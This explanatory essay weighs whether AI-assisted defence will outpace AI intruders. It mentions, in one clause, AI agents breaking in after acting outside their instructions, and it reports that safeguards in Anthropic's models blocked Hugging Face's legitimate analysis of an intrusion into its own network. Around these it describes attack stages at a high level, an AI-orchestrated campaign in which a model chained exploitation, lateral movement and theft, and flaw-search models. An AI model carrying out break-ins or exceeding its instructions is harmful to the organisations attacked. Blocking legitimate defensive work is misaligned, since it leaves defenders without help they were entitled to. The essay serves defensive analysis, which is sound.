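# Will AI-assisted defence make networks harder to breach by capable AI intruders?

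## How networks are breached and defended

A computer network is the set of machines, accounts and programs that an organisation connects and runs, and someone breaches it by gaining access that the organisation did not grant. For decades people did this by hand, with the help of software tools. AI systems built on large language models, which can write code and operate other programs, now do a growing share of the work. Some can act as AI intruders, which are AI agents that carry out most or all steps of a break-in themselves, whether a person launched them or they acted outside their instructions. Companies and governments use the same kind of system to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks and to watch for intruders. People in the field disagree about whether AI will help intruders or defenders more, and much of the disagreement arises because they are considering different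 steps of a break-in.

Attackers are usually thought to have the easier job. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review from the US scientific academies, argues that they do because an attacker needs only one vulnerability (a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do), while a defender has to secure every machine, entry point and stage of activity. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also held that attackers have historically had the advantage, but judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists asymmetries that favour defenders, who decide how the network is laid out and can watch what happens inside it, while attackers have to get through all of the defences. Both descriptions seem right at different stages of an attack,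 since one flaw is often enough to get in but much less often enough to reach the data worth stealing.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods that gives security teams a common vocabulary. It sorts the methods by purpose into 15 "tactics", from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to impact (manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data). Real break-ins skip some tactics and repeat others. The invented case below condenses them into a few steps.

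### One break-in from start to finish

The company is a wholesaler of building materials with 400 employees. It has a web shop, a stock database, a few dozen servers and a gateway through which staff log in from home. Six people run its IT, and one of them looks after security. The intruder could be a person, an AI model or a person directing an AI model; the steps are the same.

The intruder begins by sending requests to large ranges of internet addresses. Three of the machines that reply belong to the wholesaler: the web shop, the login gateway, and a file-transfer server that nobody has used for years. The replies also reveal which software each machine runs. For defence, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), a summary of the break-ins that Google's incident-response firm investigated in 2025, advises organisations to remove systems they no longer use and to isolate the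 web servers that outsiders can reach. The wholesaler could switch off the old server today, but not the gateway.

The gateway has a bug that its maker announced three weeks ago and that is listed among the CVEs, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A fix exists, but the wholesaler has put off installing it because the gateway would have to go down for an hour. Security staff call such a flaw an n-day, meaning that it is already public, usually with a fix that many systems still lack. The intruder gets in by running an exploit, which is code or a sequence of actions that makes use of a vulnerability. Installing the fix would have prevented this intrusion, but not one that used a zero-day, a vulnerability that someone uses or knows of before the maker has issued a fix. Both kinds of flaw leave a patch gap, the time during which an intruder can exploit a flaw on a system because the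 fix does not exist or nobody has installed it. Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed use in an attack, though sources count it differently. It can be negative. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean of minus seven days, because exploitation now routinely comes before the fix.

If the gateway had been up to date, the intruder could have tried a stolen password or a phone call. Exploits were the way in for 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee or a help desk into granting access, came next with 11%. Verizon's yearly breach report pools cases from many investigators and police forces. According to Security Point Break (2026), it puts exploits at 31%, up from 20% a year earlier, and credential abuse down to 13%. Some of the fall in credential abuse reflects a change in how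 Verizon sorts its cases. The defence against stolen passwords is a strong login, usually multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code or a hardware key. Callers get round it by persuading the help desk to reset it.

Once inside, the intruder installs a backdoor (a hidden program that lets it return) on the gateway. On an office PC, endpoint detection, which is software that watches each machine for suspicious behaviour and blocks it, might catch this. Many gateways and routers cannot run such software, and intruders choose them for that reason. Mandiant found that cases involving one such backdoor, BRICKSTORM, went undiscovered for an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in is often gone by the time anyone looks. Defenders can preserve that record by copying the gateway's logs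 to a separate store and keeping them for longer.

Criminals often split the work at this point, with one group getting in and another doing the damage. The median time between first access and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. An alert about minor malware, which the wholesaler's security specialist might have left until later in the day, can therefore be the only warning.

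The intruder next needs more access than an ordinary employee has. Kutscher describes intruders who use a network device's own functions to read passwords as they pass through, and the intruder can do the same on the wholesaler's gateway. With a captured password, the intruder logs in to a warehouse PC. Gaining administrator rights from there is called privilege escalation. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists system weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities as the common routes. The misconfiguration here is that the IT staff gave every PC the same administrator password, and a setup script contains a copy of it. Separate passwords, or administrator rights that expire after an hour, would have closed this route. Endpoint detection might also flag a program that searches the PC for stored passwords.

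The intruder then moves from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. The shared password works on every PC, and one of them can reach the server that controls all the company's virtual machines. The main defence is segmentation, which divides the network so that one compromised machine can reach only a few others. A warehouse PC, for example, has no need to connect to that server. A human responder could also cut the PC off from the network, given enough time. VentureBeat reports that criminal intruders tracked by the security company CrowdStrike took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. The UK AI Security Institute uses simulated networks to test how far AI agents get through these steps. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's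 help, and an AI-driven worm uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets.

Finally, the intruder copies out the customer database, deletes the backups and encrypts the storage beneath the virtual machines, which stops every server at once. An alarm on unusually large transfers might have interrupted the copying. With backups that nobody could alter, kept offline or under accounts that the main network does not control, the wholesaler could have restored its systems within days instead of having to pay a ransom or rebuild.

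If four of these defences each stopped half of the intruders who reached them, one intruder in sixteen would get past all four. This assumes that the defences fail independently. At the wholesaler they do not, because the same administrator account opens the PCs, the virtual machines and the backups. Mandiant advises organisations to take virtualisation and backup systems out of the company-wide login directory, because a shared directory is a single point of failure.

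### Bugs and misconfigurations

Two of the wholesaler's flaws need different kinds of fix, which matters for any forecast about AI. The gateway had a bug, meaning its code did something its maker did not intend. The maker can correct the code once and send the correction to every customer. The shared administrator password is a misconfiguration. The software worked as designed, so no update will change the password, and someone at the wholesaler has to notice the problem and fix it. Other common misconfigurations are permissions that are too broad, old accounts that nobody closed, and logins without a second factor.

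Misconfigurations can last a long time. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), in a passage on third parties such as suppliers, reports that half of all findings of weak passwords and permission errors took close to eight months to fix. Misconfigurations can also do as much harm as a bug. Mandiant saw intruders use misconfigured certificate services to create administrator accounts that bypassed both multi-factor authentication and password changes.

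How much an update can achieve also depends on where a company keeps its data. SecurityWeek reports that exploits accounted for only 6% of entries in the cloud break-ins Mandiant investigated, compared with 23% for voice phishing and 16% for stolen credentials. An AI system that removed every bug from the software would not have prevented most of those break-ins. Each organisation would still have to audit the settings and permissions on its own systems separately.

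### What AI does at each step

AI has mostly helped attackers with preparation. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used the models to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used them for lateral movement. The study covers one company's models and only accounts whose activity left enough detail to classify, so it is not a sample of attackers in general. Between the first and second halves of the year, these accounts' use shifted towards the later steps of an attack, with tool-building becoming less common and searching for accounts inside a network becoming more common.

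One group had already gone much further in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers connected Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands, to ordinary open-source software for testing security. The model then chained together reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and theft. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* records, for example, that it queried internal databases to find accounts with high privileges. Guru and colleagues found nothing unusual in the number of techniques the group used (30, against a median of 16). The campaign was unusual because the model carried out the steps and decided what to do next. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite the developer's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at critical decisions. In February 2026 they knew of no real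 attack that AI had carried out from end to end, but incidents in July have since made that statement out of date.

Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, and does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The wholesaler's postponed update and shared password are examples of such failures. An AI intruder can rely on the same kinds of flaws if it can find them faster and in more places.

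Defenders use AI at the same steps. Bengio and colleagues mention agents that find and repair vulnerabilities before an attacker arrives, and proposals to have AI rewrite large codebases to make them more secure. The National Academies also list detecting threats, helping respond to incidents, and sharing intelligence between organisations. At the wholesaler, a model might have found the gateway bug while the maker was still writing the code, noticed the password in the setup script, or picked out the one alert that mattered at three in the morning.

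The main question is whether defensive work can speed up as much as offensive work. The National Academies think that AI can compress reconnaissance, the discovery of vulnerabilities and social engineering into fewer steps and less time. Validating alerts, coordinating a response and installing fixes are harder to speed up, because they involve several teams and a mistake can stop the business. In the wholesaler's case, the fix had existed for three weeks, but there was no hour in which the gateway could be taken down to install it. A better bug-finder would not have solved that problem. The National Academies expect attackers to gain in the near term because defensive work is harder to speed up, though they also think that AI could give defenders a much stronger position in the longer run.

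### Four meanings of "harder to breach"

People who say that AI will make networks harder to breach may mean any of four things:

- The network has fewer exploitable flaws, counting both bugs and misconfigurations.
- Each break-in costs the intruder more in time, money, computing power or skill.
- A smaller share of attempts succeeds.
- The intruder does less damage before defenders remove it.

The number of break-ins can rise even as each attempt becomes less likely to succeed. Suppose that companies like the wholesaler face 1,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed, which makes 20 break-ins. Then AI makes attempts so cheap that the number rises to 20,000, while better defences cut the success rate to 0.5%. Each attempt is now a quarter as likely to succeed, but there are 100 break-ins, five times as many as before. Total harm is the number of attempts, times the share that succeeds, times the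 average damage of a success, so any one of these is a poor guide to total harm.

Counting flaws can mislead in a similar way. If the gateway's maker removes nine bugs out of ten and an AI model can exploit the tenth in minutes, breaking in is hardly any harder. Segmentation makes the intruder work harder and limits what they can reach with one stolen password, even though it removes no bugs.

Some measures of network defence improved in 2025 while others worsened. Organisations were the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of the cases that Mandiant investigated, up from 43% in 2024. Over the same period, the median dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before discovery, rose from 11 to 14. Mandiant attributes this rise largely to more cases of espionage and of North Korean operatives hired as IT workers, both with a median of 122 days, so it is not good evidence that defences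 got worse. Security Point Break reports from Verizon's data that organisations did more patching in 2025 but still fell behind attackers, because threats grew faster than the improvements.

An average can also hide what happens to the networks that matter most. Large companies with security teams may adopt AI defences quickly and become much harder to breach on all four counts. Trailing-edge organisations, which have old systems, few security staff and slow updates, may change very little while the tools used to attack them improve. Automated attacks take little effort per target, which makes it worthwhile for intruders to attack many such organisations. VentureBeat relays a Bloomberg report that a small group of hackers with commercial AI tools breached more than 600 firewalls of one brand, in 55 countries, within five weeks.

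Weak security at one organisation can also expose the organisations it works with. Third parties now play a part in nearly half of the breaches in Verizon's data, according to Help Net Security, and only 23% of third-party organisations had fully repaired the gaps in their multi-factor authentication. If a construction firm with excellent defences gives a wholesaler an account in its ordering system, an intruder who has the wholesaler's passwords can log in without exploiting any flaw in the construction firm's software.

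## The case that AI will make networks harder to breach

People who expect AI to favour defenders usually start by arguing that software flaws can run out. A program has a limited amount of code and so a limited number of flaws, and each flaw its maker removes is gone for good. If AI lets makers find nearly all of them, later intruders will have little left to exploit.

### A finite stock of flaws

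Mozilla's engineers used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published afterwards in April 2026, argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

Mozilla concedes that attackers have had the advantage until now. Even the makers of well-defended software did not expect to remove every flaw, and instead tried to make exploits so expensive that few attackers could afford them and those few would hesitate to use one on an ordinary target. Automated tools helped, especially fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. But fuzzing covers some parts of the code better than others, and finding the remaining flaws could take an expert months of reading. An attacker could afford that because one flaw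 was enough, while the maker would have had to pay for the same work across the whole program. Mozilla claims that a model able to read code as well as the best human researchers removes the attackers' advantage by making every discovery cheap.

Mozilla's evidence is that it has found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and the model cannot. It has also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. If models were finding entirely new kinds of flaw, there would be more flaws to fix than anyone had supposed. Mozilla thinks this unlikely, because people designed Firefox in modules that they can reason about. But a model that can find every kind of flaw may still miss many individual flaws. An earlier search of Firefox with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 fixes, less than a tenth of the two searches' combined total. The two counts may not be strictly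 comparable, but they suggest that a software maker can finish a search with most of the flaws still in place.

Makers can also search code before they release it, when no intruder can attack it yet. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the example of Google, which used AI to find a bug in the SQLite database engine that human reviewers had missed, and fixed it before release. One fix can also protect every customer. Makers have the source code, the human-readable text of the program, while an outsider may have only the finished product. This last advantage is limited because some source code is public, as Firefox's is, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could also work out exploits for closed-source programs.

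Carlini and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, base their optimism on the history of fuzzing. When large-scale fuzzing arrived, people worried that attackers would use it to find flaws faster, and attackers did. Fuzzers are now a routine part of defence, and OSS-Fuzz runs them on important open-source software. The team expects a similar pattern with language models. Attackers may gain in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, but defenders should gain more in the long term because they will fix bugs before new code ships. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a fuzzer produces only a crash, which somebody still has to turn into an exploit. Mythos Preview could often do that step too, while Anthropic's previous model almost never could.

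Anthropic has a commercial interest in this forecast, but some people who are less impressed by the company make the same one. The education company DeepLearning.AI saw elements of a publicity stunt in the model's limited release, but in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* it also predicts that defenders will have the advantage in the long term. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

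Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, writes in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) that access to advanced models is "more likely to give defenders an advantage in strengthening software" than to help attackers find flaws before the makers do. He qualifies this with "for now", and he considers AI-assisted discovery overhyped relative to the evidence so far, partly because attackers have exploited AI-found flaws at about the same low rate as other flaws. His judgement rests on half a year of data and concerns only the search for flaws. It gives the optimists some support, but is much weaker than Mozilla's talk of a decisive win.

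### Why more searching may help attackers first

If attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, it is not obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) analysed this question in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, before language models could search for flaws. They treat a better search tool as equivalent to more investment in searching, so their argument also applies to the newer tools.

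Their model has a program with N vulnerabilities. The attacker spends effort A on finding them and the defender spends effort D, in units such that one unit of effort yields one discovery on average. Each side finds a random selection. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

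The term min(N, A) is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest of the formula is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If the two sides put equal effort into a program with ten flaws and each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. That figure rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten.

When attacker and defender both put little effort into finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation". When both put in a lot of effort, the defender has already found most of the flaws the attacker finds, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call "defensive saturation". Extra investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker up to some point and the defender after it.

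The same formula gives the number of flaws an attacker must find to expect a single zero-day. In the program with ten flaws, the attacker must find two if the defender has found five, five if the defender has found eight, and all ten if the defender has found nine. The defender's last few discoveries therefore add far more to the attacker's effort than the early ones do.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along an entire border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go round the half-wall, as Germany went round the Maginot Line in 1940. The pattern holds only if the defender can cover everything, which may be impossible in some kinds of conflict. They give the example of a warship defending itself against missiles. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, so if the attacker fires twice as many missiles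 and the ship fires twice as many interceptors, twice as many missiles hit the ship. In that case, more investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker.

Some parts of a network may be impossible to check completely. A software maker can hope to check all of a program's code, but a company cannot check every phone call its help desk will receive. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and other social engineering for future work, and their formula does not cover misconfigurations or flaws with available fixes that nobody has installed. Their model therefore leaves out most of Mandiant's 2025 cases, fewer than a third of which began with an exploit.

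The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that searching for flaws does defenders little good, because an attacker would probably never have found the flaws that defenders remove. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this at low levels of investment, and cite a 2017 RAND study of zero-days that supports it but does not settle the matter. They think the argument fails once defenders find most of the flaws. They call the short-term effect of automated discovery ambiguous, but expect it to clearly favour defenders in the long run if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones appear.

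### A worked example

The following calculation illustrates the argument with invented numbers and is not an estimate for any real program. Suppose that a program has N flaws. The attacker finds each one with chance a, the defender finds each one with chance d, and the defender immediately fixes everything it finds. A flaw is usable if the attacker finds it and the defender does not, which has a chance of a(1 − d). The chance that at least one usable flaw remains is:

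P = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

The table gives the results for 20 flaws when both sides are equally good at finding them.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of usable flaws | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

When both sides find 90% of the flaws, the defender is no safer here than when both find 10%. Tools that take both sides from 10% to 50% make the defender less safe, even though it fixes five times as many flaws. The number of flaws a software maker has fixed is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how many are left.

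The number of flaws also matters, and 20 is very few for something as large as a browser. If there are 200 flaws and both sides find 99% of them, the attacker still has an 86% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. Both sides would have to find 99.9% to bring that chance back down to 18%.

### If the assumptions do not hold

The example assumes the two sides' discoveries are independent. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought highly optimised tools might overlap more than human researchers do. There is a hint of such overlap in Carlini and colleagues' searches, where they told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. In the example, a correlation of 0.8 between the two sides' discoveries cuts the chance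 of a usable flaw from 99.7% to 64% when each side finds half of the flaws, and from 85% to 30% when each finds 90%.

An attacker can also deliberately search where the defender's tools are weak. Suppose the defender's model never finds two of the 20 flaws, and a patient human attacker has a 50% chance of finding each. The attacker then has at least a 75% chance of finding a usable flaw, however well the defender searches for the other 18. Mozilla's case therefore depends on its claim that the model has no such blind spots.

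A program's stock of flaws also changes over time. Murphy and Stone point out that new features and suppliers' updates create openings, and that even a repair can introduce a new flaw. Suppose that each release adds five flaws, and that before the next release the maker finds and fixes a constant share of all the flaws present. If that share is 10%, the number left over eventually settles at 45. At 50% it settles at five, and at 90% it averages about half a flaw. A good enough search can therefore keep the number of flaws low but can't keep it at zero. If AI-written code doubled the number of new flaws to ten per release, the maker would have to find two-thirds of the flaws instead of half to keep the remainder at five. Mozilla acknowledges a similar risk, that flaws could multiply as fast as the ability to find them, or faster, if AI-written codebases become too complex for people to understand.

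The assumption that fixes are instant makes the largest difference. If both sides find 99% of the 20 flaws, but one in ten of the defender's fixes has not reached the machine under attack, the chance of a usable flaw rises from 18% to 90%. The argument therefore depends heavily on Schneier's condition that patching be quick, which is far from met at present. Garrity (2026) found that makers had released patches for only 27 of 1,611 tracked AI-discovered findings by 21 July 2026, and customers still have to install the patches.

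Finally, the two sides may not be equally skilled. If the defender finds 90% of the flaws and the attacker 10%, the chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender missed is 18%. If the figures are reversed, the attacker is almost certain to find one. Anthropic sought to give defenders this advantage when it first released Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could secure important systems before similar models became widely available.

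Murphy and Stone argue that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if defenders invest in security, and they doubt that most organisations will. Many companies, they say, spend little on it because they do not expect to be attacked. A company like the wholesaler would benefit from its software suppliers' work, but many such companies also run their own programs and systems, which no supplier will search for flaws.

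### The many steps of an attack

Optimists also argue that defenders can stop a break-in even if makers miss many flaws, because a break-in takes several steps. Each step of the break-in at the wholesaler could have failed, and each gave the defenders a chance to notice. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists nine arguments for a defensive advantage, including the time an attack takes, and nine for an offensive advantage. It concludes that there is no single answer to how AI affects the balance.

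A long attack is difficult because the intruder risks being caught at every step. Suppose that a break-in takes ten steps and that defenders have a 10% chance of catching the intruder at each. The intruder completes all ten 35% of the time. If the chance of being caught rises to 20% per step, the success rate falls to 11%, and at 30% it falls to 3%. An AI system that makes every alarm somewhat better could therefore prevent many break-ins, even if no single alarm is perfect.

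Compounding helps an improving intruder just as much. If an AI intruder raises its chance of avoiding detection at each step from 70% to 90%, its chance of completing a ten-step attack rises from 3% back to 35%. Taking fewer steps also improves its chances, and the National Academies expect AI to compress the early stages of an attack. With a 20% risk of detection at each step, cutting the attack from ten steps to five raises the intruder's success rate from 11% to 33%.

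An old objection is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that every step on a path has to succeed but any one path is enough. If an intruder has 20 separate paths into a network, each with an 11% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 90%.

That calculation assumes that the intruder can try all 20 paths. Defenders who notice the first failed attempt can disconnect the compromised machine, change the passwords and look for the other ways in. If nobody notices, an AI intruder can easily keep trying. A long chain of steps therefore protects an organisation that watches its network and responds quickly much more than it protects one that does neither.

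Software makers use the same principle within a single program. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few rights, so an attacker has to find one flaw in the code that displays the page and another in the sandbox. *When AI finds bugs*, a reply to Mozilla from Red Hat, which sells Linux software, treats the Firefox results as good news for those who already build defences in layers. The worked example partly supports this view. If each of two layers has 20 flaws and both sides find 99% of them, the attacker has a 3% chance of having a usable flaw in both layers, compared with 18% for one layer. But if both sides find half of the flaws, the chance with two layers is still 99%, so the extra layer hardly helps until the maker has found most of the flaws in each.

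In one test that Carlini and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview got through several layers of defence by combining four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

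## The case that capable intruders will exploit the gap

Pessimists mostly accept that AI can find flaws and help repair them, but they doubt that the repairs will come soon enough or reach every network. Some expect attackers to benefit first and defenders to overtake them later. Others think many organisations will never catch up, even if the best-defended companies do.

### Attackers gain first

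In the National Academies' review, Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna expect attackers to gain a temporary advantage first, because AI speeds up attacks more than it speeds up defence. The review is a "rapid expert consultation", a short format meant to inform decisions quickly, and it contains no formal findings or recommendations.

Mistakes also tend to do less harm to attackers than to defenders. An attacker's AI agent can probe many systems, try unusual inputs and keep changing its methods, and a failed attempt sets the attacker back very little. Defenders need to make each change carefully because a mistake can stop the business.

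The National Academies paper compares the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. Security was hard to measure, so it got less attention than new capabilities, which were easy to demonstrate. The industry developed safer programming practices, a security profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance only after serious incidents. The paper concludes that such a gap can last a long time, and that closing it depends on giving companies a reason to spend money on security. In its view, the stakes are higher now because the United States depends far more on its networks and AI is spreading faster than the internet did. It also warns that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend, which makes it difficult to tell whether the gap is growing.

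The National Academies paper's longer-term forecast is much more favourable to defenders. It predicts that AI will replace occasional checks with continuous ones. Software would keep an up-to-date record of every machine and its settings, and use it to search for flaws, install fixes and watch for intruders. Such a system works better with more information, and defenders can get far more information about their own network than an intruder can. The paper suggests this could give defenders a structural advantage that attackers would struggle to copy, provided investment and coordination continue.

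They do not say how long the change will take. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes England, who describes the main task as to "shorten the interval between these two regimes". When asked how long the interval would be in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), Bliss said it depends on coordination, partnership between government and companies, and incentives to invest, but gave no figure. Without a date the forecast is hard to test, since a "temporary" advantage could last two years or twenty.

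Governments and AI companies might delay intruders' access to the strongest models by controlling who can use them or restricting exports of the chips that run them. According to the National Academies report, this is unlikely to work for long, partly because anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's supervision. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to analyse an intrusion into its own network, the safeguards in Anthropic's models blocked the work, and the company had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

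### Organisations that never catch up

Murphy and Stone expect the gap to last because they doubt that most organisations will invest enough in security. They consider the outcome uncertain for "leading-edge" organisations such as Google, which spend more as the threat grows. Trailing-edge organisations often respond only after a damaging attack. They cite a UK government survey in which 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, 32% had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

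Their main example is Equifax, a large American credit-reporting company. On 6 March 2017 the Apache project announced a serious flaw in Struts, a free tool that Equifax used to build web applications. The US government alerted Equifax, which began patching immediately and finished within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. By then the attackers had copied records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and compile an accurate list of its systems, but it had done neither.

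Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits, so Murphy and Stone see its failure as a sign that such weaknesses are common. They admit that a single case cannot prove a trend.

The authors think an AI model that read system logs and network traffic might have found the forgotten application without relying on anyone's memory. They expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting suspicious activity. But such a tool has to fit each company's mix of old and new systems, which makes it slower and more expensive to adopt than a tool for reviewing code.

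Murphy and Stone think it would be a mistake for a company to wait until attackers take an interest in it, because repairs can take years and a wave of attacks would leave many companies competing for the same few specialists. Much of the harm from an attack also falls on other people, and a company that does not pay for that harm has less reason to prevent it. After the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, for example, drivers across the American South rushed to buy petrol.

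The authors' first remedy is to give one senior person the authority to change the company's systems and, in rare cases, to overrule other priorities. They also advise companies to measure how long critical fixes take to reach every machine, choose suppliers partly by their security record, use AI to review their own code, and keep a complete list of their systems. They want governments to let people sue a company that loses their data after failing to follow reasonable security practices, with a minimum standard set in law. They also want governments to subsidise security audits for small firms and fund defensive technology that requires little effort from users.

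The argument therefore holds up best as a forecast of what will happen if nobody intervenes. Murphy and Stone predicted in 2025 that trailing-edge organisations would soon face far more attacks. The AI-assisted campaign against firewalls fits that prediction, but one campaign is little evidence of how often such organisations are attacked overall.

### A working exploit is easy to test

A computer can automatically check whether an exploit gives the attacker access. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for CNAS, explains that this helps developers train models as well as helping attackers choose exploits. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeded, so the method needs a reliable score. Hacking exercises provide one because the model either retrieves a hidden piece of data or doesn't.

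Defenders cannot test their work as easily as intruders can. A fix must stop the attack without breaking anything that customers use, and nobody can try every attack to prove that a network is safe. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2025) warns that an unreliable fix can do the damage it was supposed to prevent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread outages with no attacker involved.

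An error rate that an attacker can tolerate may be unacceptable to a defender. If an attacker tries a tool that fails 99% of the time on 1,000 companies, it still produces about ten break-ins. A defensive tool that gets 99% of its changes right may cause ten outages at a company that lets it make 1,000 changes.

Optimists can reply that if a model finds a flaw and writes an exploit for it, defenders can use the exploit too. The software's maker can run it against the repaired program, along with the usual tests that everything else still works. Lohn thinks defenders have much to gain if AI can help make their changes reliable. Testing whether an exploit works also covers only part of a break-in. Withers points out that it is much harder to tell automatically whether a single step inside a network has brought an intruder closer to its goal, so models may be harder to train for lateral movement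 than for writing exploits.

Rerunning an old exploit can show only that one route is closed. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has a particular property, such as never reading memory it should not. Only a few small pieces of software and hardware have such proofs so far. AI may make them easier to write, but someone still has to define exactly what the program must and must not do, which Withers considers very difficult. For now, attackers have the advantage, especially when defenders must change live systems.

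### A published fix gives away the flaw

When a software maker releases a fix, an attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. The public CVE entry lists the affected versions and briefly describes the problem. It usually doesn't include a working exploit, so customers used to have some time to install the fix while attackers wrote one.

Language models were already reducing that effort in 2025. Murphy and Stone describe a researcher who gave GPT-4 the fixes for a flaw in Erlang's SSH library, which handles secure remote logins, and had it help write an exploit. One of the two authors also used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from their public descriptions and the code's change history. Both models are now several generations old.

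A fix can also lead attackers to similar flaws elsewhere in the same program. In 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its SharePoint file-sharing software that it did not believe anyone was exploiting. Days later, Chinese state attackers began exploiting a similar flaw that still had no fix.

Some customers cannot install a fix until the manufacturer supplies it. The repair for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, was simple. But firewalls and industrial control systems contained OpenSSL, and their owners had to wait for the manufacturers to rebuild and test their products. Murphy and Stone report that this took weeks, and that some owners never received the fix because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

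The optimists' best answer is to shorten the wait. A company that runs software for its customers on its own servers can install a fix for all of them at once. Lohn also recommends funding "live patching", which changes a running program without a restart. Live patching would have removed the wholesaler's reason for delay. Software makers could also use AI to search for similar flaws before they publish a fix, although Murphy and Stone doubt that the small volunteer teams behind much open-source software have the resources to do this.

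Installing patches faster is risky because a faulty patch also reaches everyone sooner. Withers expects attackers' speed to push defenders towards automatic patching despite this risk. If he is right, the reliability of patches will matter more than it does now.

### Small targets become worth attacking

Murphy and Stone argue that many badly defended organisations have been safe mainly because there were too few skilled attackers to attack them all. Most steps in a break-in required a person. People with the right skills could often earn a good living in legal software jobs, and fear of arrest deterred some of the others.

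AI weakens each of these limits. A model can carry out steps for an attacker and coach one who knows little about computers. It can also remove clues that investigators use to identify attackers, such as reused code and the hours they work. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to develop new ways of tracing attacks, but only after a period in which attackers are harder to identify.

An invented example shows how much the cost of an attempt matters. Suppose an attempt on the wholesaler has a 2% chance of ending in a $50,000 ransom, so it is worth $1,000 on average. If it takes a week of work that a criminal values at $3,000, the criminal would leave the company alone. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50, the attempt becomes profitable. To make it unprofitable again, the wholesaler would have to cut the attacker's chance of success from 2% to below 0.1%.

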